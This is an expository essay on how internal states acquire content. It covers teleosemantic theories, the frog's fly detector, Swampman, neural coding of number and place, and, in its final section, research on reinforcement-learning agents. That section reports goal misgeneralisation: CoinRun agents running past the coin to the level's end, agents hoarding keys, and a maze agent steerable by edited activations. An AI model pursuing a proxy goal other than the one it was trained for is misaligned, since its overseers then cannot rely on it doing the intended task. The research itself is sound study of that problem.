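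A state correlates with many conditions, but it represents only the one whose correlation with it plays an *unmediated* part in explaining how the system achieved its task functions. R's correlation with flies helps explain how frogs got fed without any further facts about what flies correlate with, whereas its correlation with small dark things helps only when we add that such things tend to be flies. The same reasoning excludes patterns of light on the retina, even though R follows them more closely. It also favours "a fly at this place" over "a fly somewhere nearby", since different cells direct the tongue to different places.

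Shea's practical test for this is which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger. Suppose R occurs 100 times. Ten are misfires with nothing there, and the other 90 occur with small dark things, four in five of which are flies. If the tongue never misses, the frog gets 72 flies. If R always occurred with a small dark thing, the frog would get 80. If R always occurred with a fly, it would get 100. So the test favours "fly".

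But suppose five of those 100 flies carry a disease. Then the frog would do better still if R always coincided with a *healthy* fly. Shea replies that the test is only a guide, and that causal explanations don't normally list every obstacle that happened to be absent. His theory therefore requires facts about which explanation is the most direct, and he acknowledges that if explanation turned out to depend on people's interests, content would too. Egan criticizes the theory on this point.

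Structural correspondence, like correlation, can give internal states their content, but structural correspondences are easy to find. Shea remarks that, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and rivers of India. A correspondence gives states their content only if the system is sensitive to the relation among its own states, the relation in the world matters to the system's task functions, and the match between the two relations directly helps explain how the system performs those functions.

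Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. The calls can be ordered by how high off the ground each predator is usually found, but the monkeys never compare one call with another, so they don't use this order. They use only the correlation between each call and its predator. The frog's R works the same way.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Jerry Fodor asks us to imagine that, where frogs evolved, all flies were small dark moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies was then exactly as good for frogs as snapping at small dark moving things. He concludes that the history doesn't determine which of the two the detector is for, so the content depends on how we choose to describe it.

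Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. The prey's being small and dark did not nourish the frog. This is a good reply, but Neander can use the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion, because the prey's nutritional value did not make retinal cells fire. Each property caused something at a different stage of the process, so the three theories have different implications for the same snap.

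| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: "food" | Neander: "small, dark, moving" | Shea: "fly" or "flying nutritious object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An inedible dark pellet in flight | Error | Correct | Error |
| A nourishing dark pellet in flight | Correct | Correct | Undecided |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Error | Error | Error |

Shea accepts that R's content is undecided. He thinks the biological and ecological categories explain the frog's success equally well, so he says only that R represents something "flyish".

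An experimenter could in principle test the slow loop in the same way as one tests for a controlled variable. Some frogs would live for many generations among nourishing pellets that look like flies, and others among flies bred to contain no nourishment. Both groups would get enough other food to survive. Snapping should persist among the pellets and gradually disappear among the empty flies, which would show that nourishment, rather than flies as such, maintains the habit. Neander could accept this result and still deny that R means food, because she doesn't dispute that snapping is useful for getting nourishment.

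Paul Pietroski's invented animals, the kimus, show how much the two links can differ. A mutation makes kimus enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks the kimus plainly see red and have no thoughts about snorfs. Neander's theory gives the same result. Millikan accepts that on her theory the signal means something like "fewer snorfs this way", and Shea says the same of kimus that are as simple as a frog. All four predict that kimus would run to a red flag planted among the snorfs. They disagree only on whether this would be a mistake about snorfs or a correct response to red.

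Some philosophers decline to choose a single candidate. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that played a causal role. Bergman argues that R's content is mildly indeterminate, like that of a vague word, and that this explains why able people keep disagreeing about it. Bergman's view seems the most reasonable one for the frog, because the history rules out thousands of candidates but leaves three or four, and the frog does nothing else with R that would narrow them further.

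### A frog without a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles producing an exact copy of him, now called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If functions come from a history of selection or learning, his internal states have no functions, and if content comes from functions, those states aren't about anything.

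The example shows the difference between the claim that feedback makes content and the claim that it only reveals content. Any experiment on Swampman in his first minute would give the same result as on Davidson. Yet if past feedback makes content, Swampman's internal states have none.

Most people feel that Swampman has thoughts, and teleosemanticists have responded in several ways. Neander suggests that the feeling comes from habit, because in real life anything so intricately organised has a history of design or selection. She and Millikan also argue that thoughts without a history may seem possible but be impossible, just as water without H₂O once seemed possible but isn't. David Papineau grants that Swampman might have thoughts and says that his theory concerns only what thoughts are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up the attempt to say what content is. Others,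 including Bence Nanay, define functions by what would help an organism rather than what did. That gives Swampman content at once, but Shea objects that almost anything would help in some circumstances, and that future benefits can't explain why a system acts as it does now.

Shea is more willing than most to grant Swampman content. He imagines two macaques that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. When they first appear, he says, neither is in any real sense getting it wrong. Soon, though, the accurate monkey has gained food and learned from its reaching, so the reaching has a function and the states that guide it have content. On older theories, which relied on evolution alone, a swamp monkey's states would have no content even after a long life of learning.

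This result is less odd, but still odd, because a swamp frog catches its first fly by exactly the same mechanism as its hundredth. If the first catch can be explained without content, one may wonder what content adds to an explanation of the hundredth. Shea replies that content helps explain more than a single tongue movement. Once the frog has fed itself for a while, its success in catching flies helps explain why it is still alive and catching them, and R's correlation with flies explains that success. Someone who wanted only to predict the next strike would not need to appeal to content.

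### Whether function is enough for truth

Hutto and Myin accept nearly all of this history but deny that it produces content. They grant that states like R respond reliably to outside conditions, guide behaviour, and exist because selection favoured them for doing both. Such states target things in the world, but in their view it doesn't follow that the states represent those things truly or falsely. They think content in the full sense arose only with social practices, and they call the difficulty of explaining it in biological terms the Hard Problem of Content.

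In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) divide this objection into two demands. A state with content must be able to be true or false, and it must represent its object in a particular way. For example, a person can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star.

On truth, they agree that adding a function to a correlation may not be enough, and that theories like Dretske's and Neander's are open to this criticism. But in Millikan's theory, a signal between a producer and a consumer that evolved together is supposed to correspond to something, and what that is depends on what the consumer needs. Such a signal can be false, whereas smoke can occur without fire but can't be false. If a shadow sets off R, the correspondence is missing, so the signal is false and the strike fails for that reason. If R misfires just as a fly happens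 to be in the right place, the signal is true by accident and the frog eats.

John Haugeland had raised a harder case, in which a species of bird lives among butterflies, some of them poisonous. The birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. They also avoid butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, though these are good to eat. Haugeland says that we can't call this a mistake, since every normal bird does it and nothing makes yellow the real target. He thinks that genuine error requires a creature to be committed to objects behaving consistently, so that it could check a colour in more than one way. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might itself be a matter of function. A more direct reply is that, on Millikan's theory, the birds' signal would mean "poisonous", not "yellow". It would then be false of every striped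 butterfly, however many birds responded the same way, because a signal only has to be right often enough for selection to have favoured it.

The other demand, that a state represent its object in one way and not another, is harder to meet. Hutto and Myin argue that selection can't meet it, because an explanation by selection holds however one describes the thing selected. Shea's point about causes answers part of this, since selection does distinguish food from small dark things. But those are different properties, and the point doesn't show that selection could give a frog two ways of thinking about the *same* property. Mann and Pain deny that content requires this, rather than claiming that selection provides it, and cite Millikan's attempt to solve the puzzles about the morning star without it.

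They also suspect that the dispute about truth may be merely verbal. Both sides describe the frog's eye, tongue and history in the same way, and both say that something has gone wrong when the frog snaps at a shadow. If "false" means that the signal fails to match what it is supposed to match, and that this mismatch explains what went wrong, then R can be false. Anyone who thinks falsity requires more than that needs to explain what is missing.

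### Signals with several users

R leads to one kind of movement. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* lists three ways in which states in larger brains differ. First, a neuron may have thousands of connections, so there is rarely just one producer and one consumer. Second, many states are isolated, meaning that they are caused by other neurons and affect only other neurons, many steps away from any prey or movement. Third, signals run backwards as well as forwards, so connected areas are both producers and consumers for each other.

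Some critics conclude that there is no principled way to say which part of a brain is the consumer. Artiga thinks that goes too far, because neuroscientists investigate such questions. For example, on one hypothesis about two brain areas that respond to faces, the occipital face area does the early processing and sends its results to the fusiform face area. On another, the order is reversed. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. But Artiga agrees that the simple model needs extending, and he turns to signalling games to extend it.

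In the simplest game, a sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and produces one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each act suits one state, and both players gain if the receiver chooses the act that suits the actual state. The signals mean nothing at the start. There are 16 combinations of sender's rule and receiver's rule, and only two succeed every time. If players who do well leave more descendants, almost any starting population will evolve to use one of those two. The senders and receivers then have functions in the teleosemantic sense, because selection has kept each of them for what it does.

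Brian Skyrms and others have studied larger games. Suppose an insect is equally likely to be in any quarter of a frog's view. One detector registers only left or right, and another only high or low. A frog that used neither detector would hit the insect one time in four, a frog that used one would hit it half the time, and a frog that used both would hit it every time. Skyrms found evidence that arrangements like this can evolve. Chains in which a middle player only passes signals on can also evolve, which answers the worry about isolation. In a game with a loop, the receiver first signals which observation it needs, and the sender then makes that observation. Artiga compares this with an experiment in which researchers cooled V5, an area of macaques' brains that responds to motion. Activity fell in earlier visual areas that send signals to V5, so V5 must normally influence them in return.

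These models show that signals in complicated networks can acquire functions, but not what the signals mean, which Artiga leaves open. His worked example also has two senders and one receiver. Shea discusses the reverse case, in which one state has several users. In the worm *C. elegans*, pressure at the front triggers a reflex that steadies the worm. This reflex would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives the worm forward also switches the reflex off. Shea gives the signal two contents, an instruction to the muscles to move forward and a report to the reflex that the worm is about to do so, because each explains a different part of the worm's success.

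Feedback can also favour different outcomes at different levels. Artiga notes that a neuron may benefit, through a better energy supply or stronger connections, from activity that does nothing for the animal. The same conflict can arise in a whole animal, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Learning has given the lever-pressing a function, though it does not help the rat survive or breed. Shea counts this as a real function that can support real content, but he thinks content explains less in such cases than when an animal finds food, where selection, learning and survival all favour the same outcome.

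## Neurons for number and place: ruling out features that vary together

Philosophers who argue about the frog's detector mostly ask what natural selection favoured it for doing. Neuroscientists usually start by showing an animal many different things, recording when a neuron fires, and working out which feature the firing follows. Often the experiment contains no feedback loop through the world, since a monkey looking at eight dots on a screen cannot change the dots.

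Features rarely change one at a time. Eight dots usually cover more of the screen than four and sit closer together, so a neuron that fires more for eight could be responding to the number of dots, their total area or their spacing. To tell these apart, experimenters vary the features independently. They do the same with a rectangle's area and perimeter in the test for the controlled variable, but there they want to find out what a person's actions keep steady rather than what makes a neuron fire.

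### Ripe apples and red apples

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for claims about what neurons represent into four kinds. In their example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one, while an experimenter records r, the response of some neurons. The experimenter thinks r represents ripeness, s. But ripe apples tend to be red, so r might represent colour, n, instead.

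Three of the four measures use entropy, the measure of unpredictability in Conant and Ashby's proof. The entropy of ripeness is H(s) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over its possible values, and it equals 1 bit if half the apples are ripe. H(s | r) is the average uncertainty about ripeness that remains after observing the neurons' response. The difference between the two, I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r), is the information the response carries about ripeness.

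- Sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s). It is 1 if anyone who knew the response could work out the ripeness with certainty.
- Specificity is I(s; r) / H(r). It is 1 if anyone who knew the ripeness could work out the response with certainty.
- Invariance to colour is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). It is 1 if colour makes no difference to the response among equally ripe apples.
- Conditional sensitivity is I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). This is sensitivity to ripeness among apples of the same colour.

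Two invented cells show how the measures work. Cell A responds to colour and cell B to ripeness, both with some noise.

| Apple | Share of all apples | Probability that A fires | Probability that B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe and red | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ripe and green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unripe and red | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unripe and green | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is 1 bit. When B fires, the apple is ripe nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so B's sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53. When A fires, the apple is ripe 74% of the time, because most red apples are ripe. That leaves 0.83 bits, so even A, the colour cell, is somewhat sensitive to ripeness.

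| Measure | Cell A (colour) | Cell B (ripeness) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Invariance to colour | 0.57 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness, given colour | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row gives cell A away. Among apples of one colour, its firing carries no information about ripeness. (Sensitivity and specificity match here only because H(s) and H(r) are both 1 bit. If the experimenter recorded B together with a neighbouring cell that fires at random half the time, sensitivity would stay at 0.53 but specificity would halve, because half the variation in r would have nothing to do with ripeness.)

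Now suppose that every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green. Both cells then score 0.53 for sensitivity and specificity. Both also score a perfect 1 for invariance to colour, even the cell that responds only to colour, because colour never changes among equally ripe apples. Conditional sensitivity is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. So a high invariance score is evidence of invariance only if the experimenter has varied the rival feature independently.

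Some rival features always occur together. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, recall the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of animals with hearts, which all have kidneys too. Thinking of an animal as having a heart is different from thinking of it as having a kidney, but correlations can't explain the difference. The method also compares only the features that someone has thought to include, as with the rectangle.

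Sensitivity alone also brings back the distality problem, because the eye always carries at least as much information about an object as any later stage that depends on the eye. Baker and colleagues note that signals leaving the retina contain information about what an object is, but in a format that later neurons can't easily use. According to Pohl and colleagues, later stages tend to be more specific to complex features and more invariant to simple ones such as an object's orientation.

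The fourth measure, functionality, is whether the brain uses r as information about s. Probabilities alone can't establish this, because activity might spill over from r into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision, and that area would still predict whether the person eats the apple. The best evidence comes from changing r directly while the apple stays the same.

### Number, area and spacing

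Separating number from everything that normally goes with it takes careful choice of displays. Here are three invented ones, with areas in square centimetres.

| Display | Dots | Area of each dot | Total area of dots | Region the dots cover | Dots per unit of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 200 | 0.04 |

A neuron that follows total area or density would respond the same way to displays 1 and 3, and one that follows dot size or region size would respond the same way to displays 2 and 3. If a neuron responds the same way to displays 1 and 2 but differently to display 3, it is following number or some mixture of the other features. One such mixture is total area multiplied by region size, which is 800 in the first two displays and 1,600 in the third. A fourth display, with four small dots in the smaller region,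 would rule that mixture out.

However, no experiment can change the number of dots while holding every other feature constant, because the number equals the dots' total area divided by their average area. Experimenters therefore hold different features constant in different displays, or choose displays in which number, dot size and spacing vary as independently as possible.

Pohl and colleagues review the results. Nieder, Freedman and Miller found that neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the number of dots even when density, shape or covered area stayed the same. Other experiments found neurons that follow number in the parietal cortex, further back, and Nieder later found some that do so whether the monkey sees the items or hears them. This is strong evidence, since a series of sounds has no area or density on a screen. (It does have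 a duration and a rate, which need controlling in turn.)

However, other results suggest that the parietal cortex may represent a blend of number and size. When Harvey and colleagues scanned people's parietal cortex with functional MRI, the number that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. Pinel and colleagues found overlapping parietal areas that responded both to the number a written numeral stands for and to how large the numeral was on the screen. But each MRI measurement pools many neurons, so it could show a blend even if no single neuron does.

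Pohl and colleagues suggest that both sets of findings could be right. The neurons may usually signal quantity in general and become tuned to number specifically when a task requires it. Goals would then have some influence over what a state represents, but it would remain unclear whether they create the content or change how the neurons respond.

Researchers have also interfered with the parietal cortex. Magnetic pulses over it made people worse at processing number, and a drug that silenced number-sensitive neurons in monkeys stopped the monkeys' responses to number. The brain evidently uses this area to judge number, but it could do so even if the neurons there mix number with size, as long as later neurons can separate the two.

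### Location, views and landmarks

In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky discovered place cells, neurons in the hippocampus (a brain structure also important for memory) that fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Each place has its own sights, smells and sounds, and an animal often reaches it by the same movements, so any of these could be making the cell fire.

Experimenters change cues one at a time to test whether a cell responds to them. Place cells follow location only if the animal has some visual cues, but they don't depend on any single one. Moving stripes across the rat's view doesn't make them fire, nor does changing smells or sounds. Sharp, Kubie and Muller recorded place cells in an enclosure that looked the same from opposite sides, where a cell that followed the view alone would fire equally in both matching places. They concluded that several senses and memory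 all contribute to the firing.

Movement is easiest to separate from location in an open box, where a wandering animal crosses each spot in many directions. If a cell fires at a spot whichever way the animal is going, its firing doesn't depend on a particular turn. On a narrow track, the animal passes each spot in only two directions, and many place cells fire in only one of them.

These experiments also showed that "location" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a cell fires when a rat is 30 cm from a box of food. If someone moves the box half a metre, the cell might keep firing in the same part of the room, or it might fire 30 cm from the box's new position. Gothard and colleagues found cells of both kinds, which they couldn't have told apart if the box had stayed in place.

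### Changing the neuron instead of the world

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that representations in the brain are no longer something that theorists merely suppose to exist. In their view, neuroscientists observe and manipulate them routinely. They give three criteria for a sensory representation:

1. The signal carries information about something outside the system.
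2. A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar outside conditions.
3. The system uses these signals to guide behaviour.

For commands to the muscles, the criteria apply in the opposite direction, from signal to outcome. The signal must correlate with a future state of the body or surroundings, similar signals must map onto similar future states, and the signal must cause the movements that bring the future state about.

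Their main example of a sensory representation is MT, an area of the monkey's brain that responds to motion. Each neuron there responds most strongly to motion in one direction, and neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions, which meets the first two criteria. For the third, Salzman and colleagues stimulated a small cluster of neurons with a weak current while monkeys judged which way something was moving. The monkeys' answers shifted towards the cluster's direction, which shows that the activity can change the judgement. When other researchers silenced MT with chemicals, monkeys became much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks, so the judgement normally depends on that activity.

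Changing the neuron shows whether the brain uses it, but neither intervention shows which of several features that vary together the signal is about. Suppose the person with the apples judges ripeness by colour. If an experimenter stimulates cell A, the person will eat a green apple, whether we describe A as a cell for red or a poor cell for ripe. To separate those descriptions, the experimenter has to change the apples so that colour and ripeness no longer vary together.

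The claim to have *observed* representations also goes slightly too far by Thomson and Piccinini's own definition. They accept a version of teleosemantics on which a sensory state represents something only if the system producing it has the function of producing states that carry information about that thing and can guide behaviour towards it. None of their three criteria tests for such a function. An electrode can show that a monkey uses MT to judge motion today, but not the history that most teleosemantic theories require for a function. Even a newly created swamp monkey, which has no such history, would meet all three criteria.

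### A code for whom?

Neuroscientists often describe such findings by saying that a neuron "encodes" location or number. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its signals stand for. An experimenter can match a place cell's firing to a rat's position because a camera above the box shows where the rat is, but the rat has only its own brain activity and whatever reaches its senses.

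Mirski and Bickhard (2019) make the same point by arguing that the theory is circular. They argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already represents the signal, the thing it stands for and the relation between them, but the theory was supposed to explain how anything comes to represent something.

This argument succeeds against the view that correlation is enough for content, but it has less force against theories that appeal to use. The neurons that receive a place cell's signal only have to respond in ways that suit an animal in the north corner. This requires no knowledge that the signal goes with that corner, just as the frog's tongue mechanism requires no knowledge of flies.

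Codes can still mislead neuroscientists, and *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) gives an example. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds partly by comparing their loudness at the two ears, and for decades researchers thought they had found the neurons whose firing rates encode the difference. In 2018, Franken and colleagues showed that experimenters had mistakenly been recording local neurons instead of the ones that send signals on to other areas. The recorded cells were sensitive to the difference in loudness, but nobody had established that the brain used them to locate sounds.

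Brette's critics doubt that the word "code" causes the trouble. Harnad (2019) says in *Codes, communication and cognition* that Brette would have to find some ability that scientists can't explain if they call sensory activity a code, and that the word "representation" raises the same question of *to whom*. In a passage from *Codes, Functions, and Causes* that Brette quotes, Barack and Jaegle (2019) argue that one-way links between pairs of elements are consistent with a circular system overall. Brette answers with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn, but all three together are stuck, and studying the pairs wouldn't reveal why. This is a fair warning about explaining a whole brain one neuron at a time, but it doesn't show that a particular neuron's signal lacks content.

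Brette proposes that an animal builds up meaning from relations between its actions and what it then senses. He draws on Bickhard's view that to represent something is to anticipate how an interaction with it would go. Place cells suit this proposal well. Suppose that running forward from the place where one cell fires always leads to the place where a second cell fires, and that turning round leads back. The rat can learn this without a camera to track its position. It can also discover its mistakes, because it may run forward and find itself somewhere unexpected.

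Anticipation has an advantage over bare correlation because it gives an animal a way to find out that it is wrong. But a rat's anticipation could be about a corner of the room or only about the sights and smells that come next, and the rat would be surprised on the same occasions either way. Brette concedes that the approach raises more questions than it solves. Middlebrooks (2026) reports in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* that Brette has since extended his criticism to computation and prediction in a book, *The Brain, In Theory*.

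### When the loop is open

Brette doesn't think feedback control can replace representation either. A simple animal might find the source of a sound by turning its head until the sound was equally loud in both ears. But a cat can hear a click that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes to where the click came from, even though there is no longer any sound to balance. Brette thinks theories centred on feedback control, including Powers's, fail to explain this.

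In one short-term memory task that Thomson and Piccinini describe, a spot appears on a screen and vanishes, and after a delay of several seconds a monkey earns a reward by looking at where the spot was. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing throughout the delay, and each prefers certain positions of the spot. But the position of the spot always matches the direction of the coming eye movement, so the firing could represent either. Funahashi and colleagues separated the two by having monkeys look in the *opposite* direction on some trials. In 59% of the neurons, firing depended on where the spot had been, and in 25% it depended on the direction of the movement. Damage to this area made monkeys worse at looking towards remembered spots, but not towards spots that stayed on the screen.

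No loop connects the monkey with the spot during the delay, although rewards on earlier trials taught the monkey what to do with its memory. Place cells are active even when there is no task. When a rat sleeps or rests, its place cells often fire again in the same order as when it ran a route, which neuroscientists call replay. The rat isn't on the route, and the firing changes nothing that it senses.

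De Lavilléon and colleagues used activity during sleep to test what place cells do. Whenever a chosen place cell fired in a sleeping animal, they stimulated a reward pathway in its brain. After the animal woke and returned to the enclosure, it headed for the place where that cell normally fires. The experimenters had paired the reward only with the cell's firing, yet the animal acted as if the place were good. A sceptic could say that the firing itself had become rewarding, so the animal stayed wherever the cell fired. That would explain why the animal stayed in the place, but it would explain less well why the animal set out for it from somewhere else.

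Ramirez and colleagues produced a false memory in a similar way. They labelled the neurons that were active while an animal explored one chamber, and later stimulated those neurons while shocking the animal in a different chamber. The animal then froze when it was returned to the first chamber, where it had never been shocked. Its mistaken fear was about that chamber because the stimulated neurons had been active there earlier.

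A place cell also differs from the frog's detector in having no single output. When Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells for a spot where an animal had found rewards, it behaved as if it were at that spot. When they stimulated cells for its starting point, it behaved as if it were there instead. What an animal does when a place cell fires depends on what it has learned about the place and what it currently wants. A rat might use the same cell to find food, get back to its nest and avoid a corner where it once met a cat.

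As with Joan's cat, this variety helps to narrow the content. "There is food here" would explain the success of a rat that only ever ate in the north corner, but not of one that also sleeps there and still finds its way after the food has moved. Relations between place cells may matter too. On Shea's theory, a correspondence between the cells and the room can give the cells content if the animal relies on it, for instance to choose a route. Goals alone wouldn't distinguish the corner from the views and smells that occur only there, but the experiments with cues help to distinguish them.

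Feedback may well have helped to produce the map, since a rat learns its surroundings by moving and sensing what changes. But this is a weaker kind of feedback than a thermostat or a reward provides. It has no set-point, and a rat can learn a maze's layout by wandering through it without finding any food. Anyone who thinks feedback gives place cells their content must either count all such exploration as feedback or appeal to the natural selection that gave rats a hippocampus.

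Birdsong is a harder case, because the bird gets its memory by listening. Thomson and Piccinini describe how a young songbird hears an adult sing and remembers the song, in some species for months, without practising it. It then begins to babble, compares what it hears itself sing with what it remembers, and gradually corrects the difference. A bird deafened before it starts to sing never gets the song right. So the bird needs feedback to copy the song, with its memory as the set-point, but it formed that memory before the loop existed.

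The memory seems to be about the adult's song even before the bird begins correcting itself, since the bird corrects itself towards that song and not another only because of what it already remembers. A defender of feedback could deny this, but would do better to argue that selection gave the memory its function by favouring birds that stored songs for later copying. This can explain why the memory is a standard for the bird's own singing. But selection favoured storing whatever song the adult happened to sing, so which song the memory is of depends on what the bird heard.

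## Game-playing agents trained on one goal or many

A young songbird corrects its singing towards a song it remembers, but a program that learns a video game by reinforcement learning has no example to copy. It gets only a number, the reward, when something in the game goes well, and has to learn to play from that number.

Researchers call the trained player an agent. It is usually a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and gives a probability for each possible move. Its weights, often millions of numbers, determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The weights start out random, so the agent plays randomly at first. When a series of moves earns more reward than expected, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those moves more likely in similar situations. When the moves earn less than expected, the algorithm makes them less likely.

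Two feedback loops run during training. In the first, each move changes the picture on the screen, which affects the next move. In the second, slower loop, the rewards for those moves change the weights. On Shea's account, this kind of learning can give behaviour a function, as it does when a rat learns to press a lever. After training, the weights stay fixed, so only the loop through the screen remains.

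### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agents earned a reward of 10 only for touching the coin. The coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that headed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that simply headed right.

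The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them for something other than what it was trained to do.

The case resembles Fodor's imagined frogs, and Shea's reply about causes applies, since touching the coin caused the reward and touching the wall did not. So one can say that running right had the function of reaching the coin, and that the state driving the agent to the right is mistaken once the coin has moved. Neander would presumably call the same state correct, because it responds to the location of the end of the level, which has not changed. Moving the coin shows which feature guides the agent, but the two sides could agree on that and still disagree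 about whether the state is mistaken.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for the coin, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere.

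The 2% result shows that even a small difference in reward can change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent that always runs right touches a randomly placed coin by accident half the time. If coins are randomly placed in 2% of levels, its average reward is 9.9, only 1% less than the 10 earned by an agent that always gets the coin. If both agents earned the same, the reward could not favour the coin over the end of the level.

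Most training maximises average reward, so rare levels have little effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an alternative based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. In a level where the runner misses the coin, its regret is the full 10, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist under training that nearly maximises average reward, but not under training that nearly minimises the worst-case expected regret. In simple grid worlds, methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. These methods still need some training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

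In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, with no information about reward there, and it learned to go for the coin. The images from these levels showed that the coin is not always at the end of the level, but not which of the two the agent had earlier been rewarded for reaching. Something in the learning method must therefore have favoured the coin.

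### One reward, several goals

The CoinRun network has two outputs. The actor selects the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses this estimate to calculate whether a move went better than expected. Both outputs depend on the same earlier layers.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall and kept moving right, whereas an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there. Yet the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The same history of reward had therefore tied the actor to a direction and the critic to a place.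 A state in the shared layers could affect both, so it is hard to tell what that state is about from either output alone.

One experiment used a game with keys and chests to separate a goal from the means of achieving it. Agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many they were carrying. Although only opening chests earned rewards, the agents had learned to pursue keys, and apparently anything on the screen that looked like one.

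When the reward leaves a choice open, the agent's behaviour depends on the network's own tendencies. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that agents trained on coloured shapes tended to follow shape more than colour, although the rewards favoured neither feature.

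Brown and Young trained 108 agents, some to reach one object and others to reach one object and then, in later training, another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were orderly enough that scores assigned to the objects predicted which of two an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Features of an early goal often stayed attractive after later training no longer rewarded them. When two goals shared a feature, such as being red, reversing the order of training could considerably change the agent's preferences. A theory that derives the content of internal states from past feedback therefore has to account for the order of the rewards as well as what earned them.

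### Cheese in a maze

An agent's behaviour does not reveal everything its network registers. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right-hand corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, in mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for path length.

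About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In eleven of them, high activations marked the position of the cheese. (Networks of this type apply the same detectors everywhere in an image, which probably explains why the channels could follow cheese to places where it had never been in training.)

Mini and colleagues tested what the channels did by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the cheese's position.

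The experimenters also set just one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese's location.

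The edited activation resembles a set-point, since moving it changes where the agent goes. But Mini and colleagues did not identify any part of the network that compares it with the agent's position. They also measured how the activations differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there. Like the hunger neurons that Byrnes describes, the channels are one influence on behaviour among others and need not store a target.

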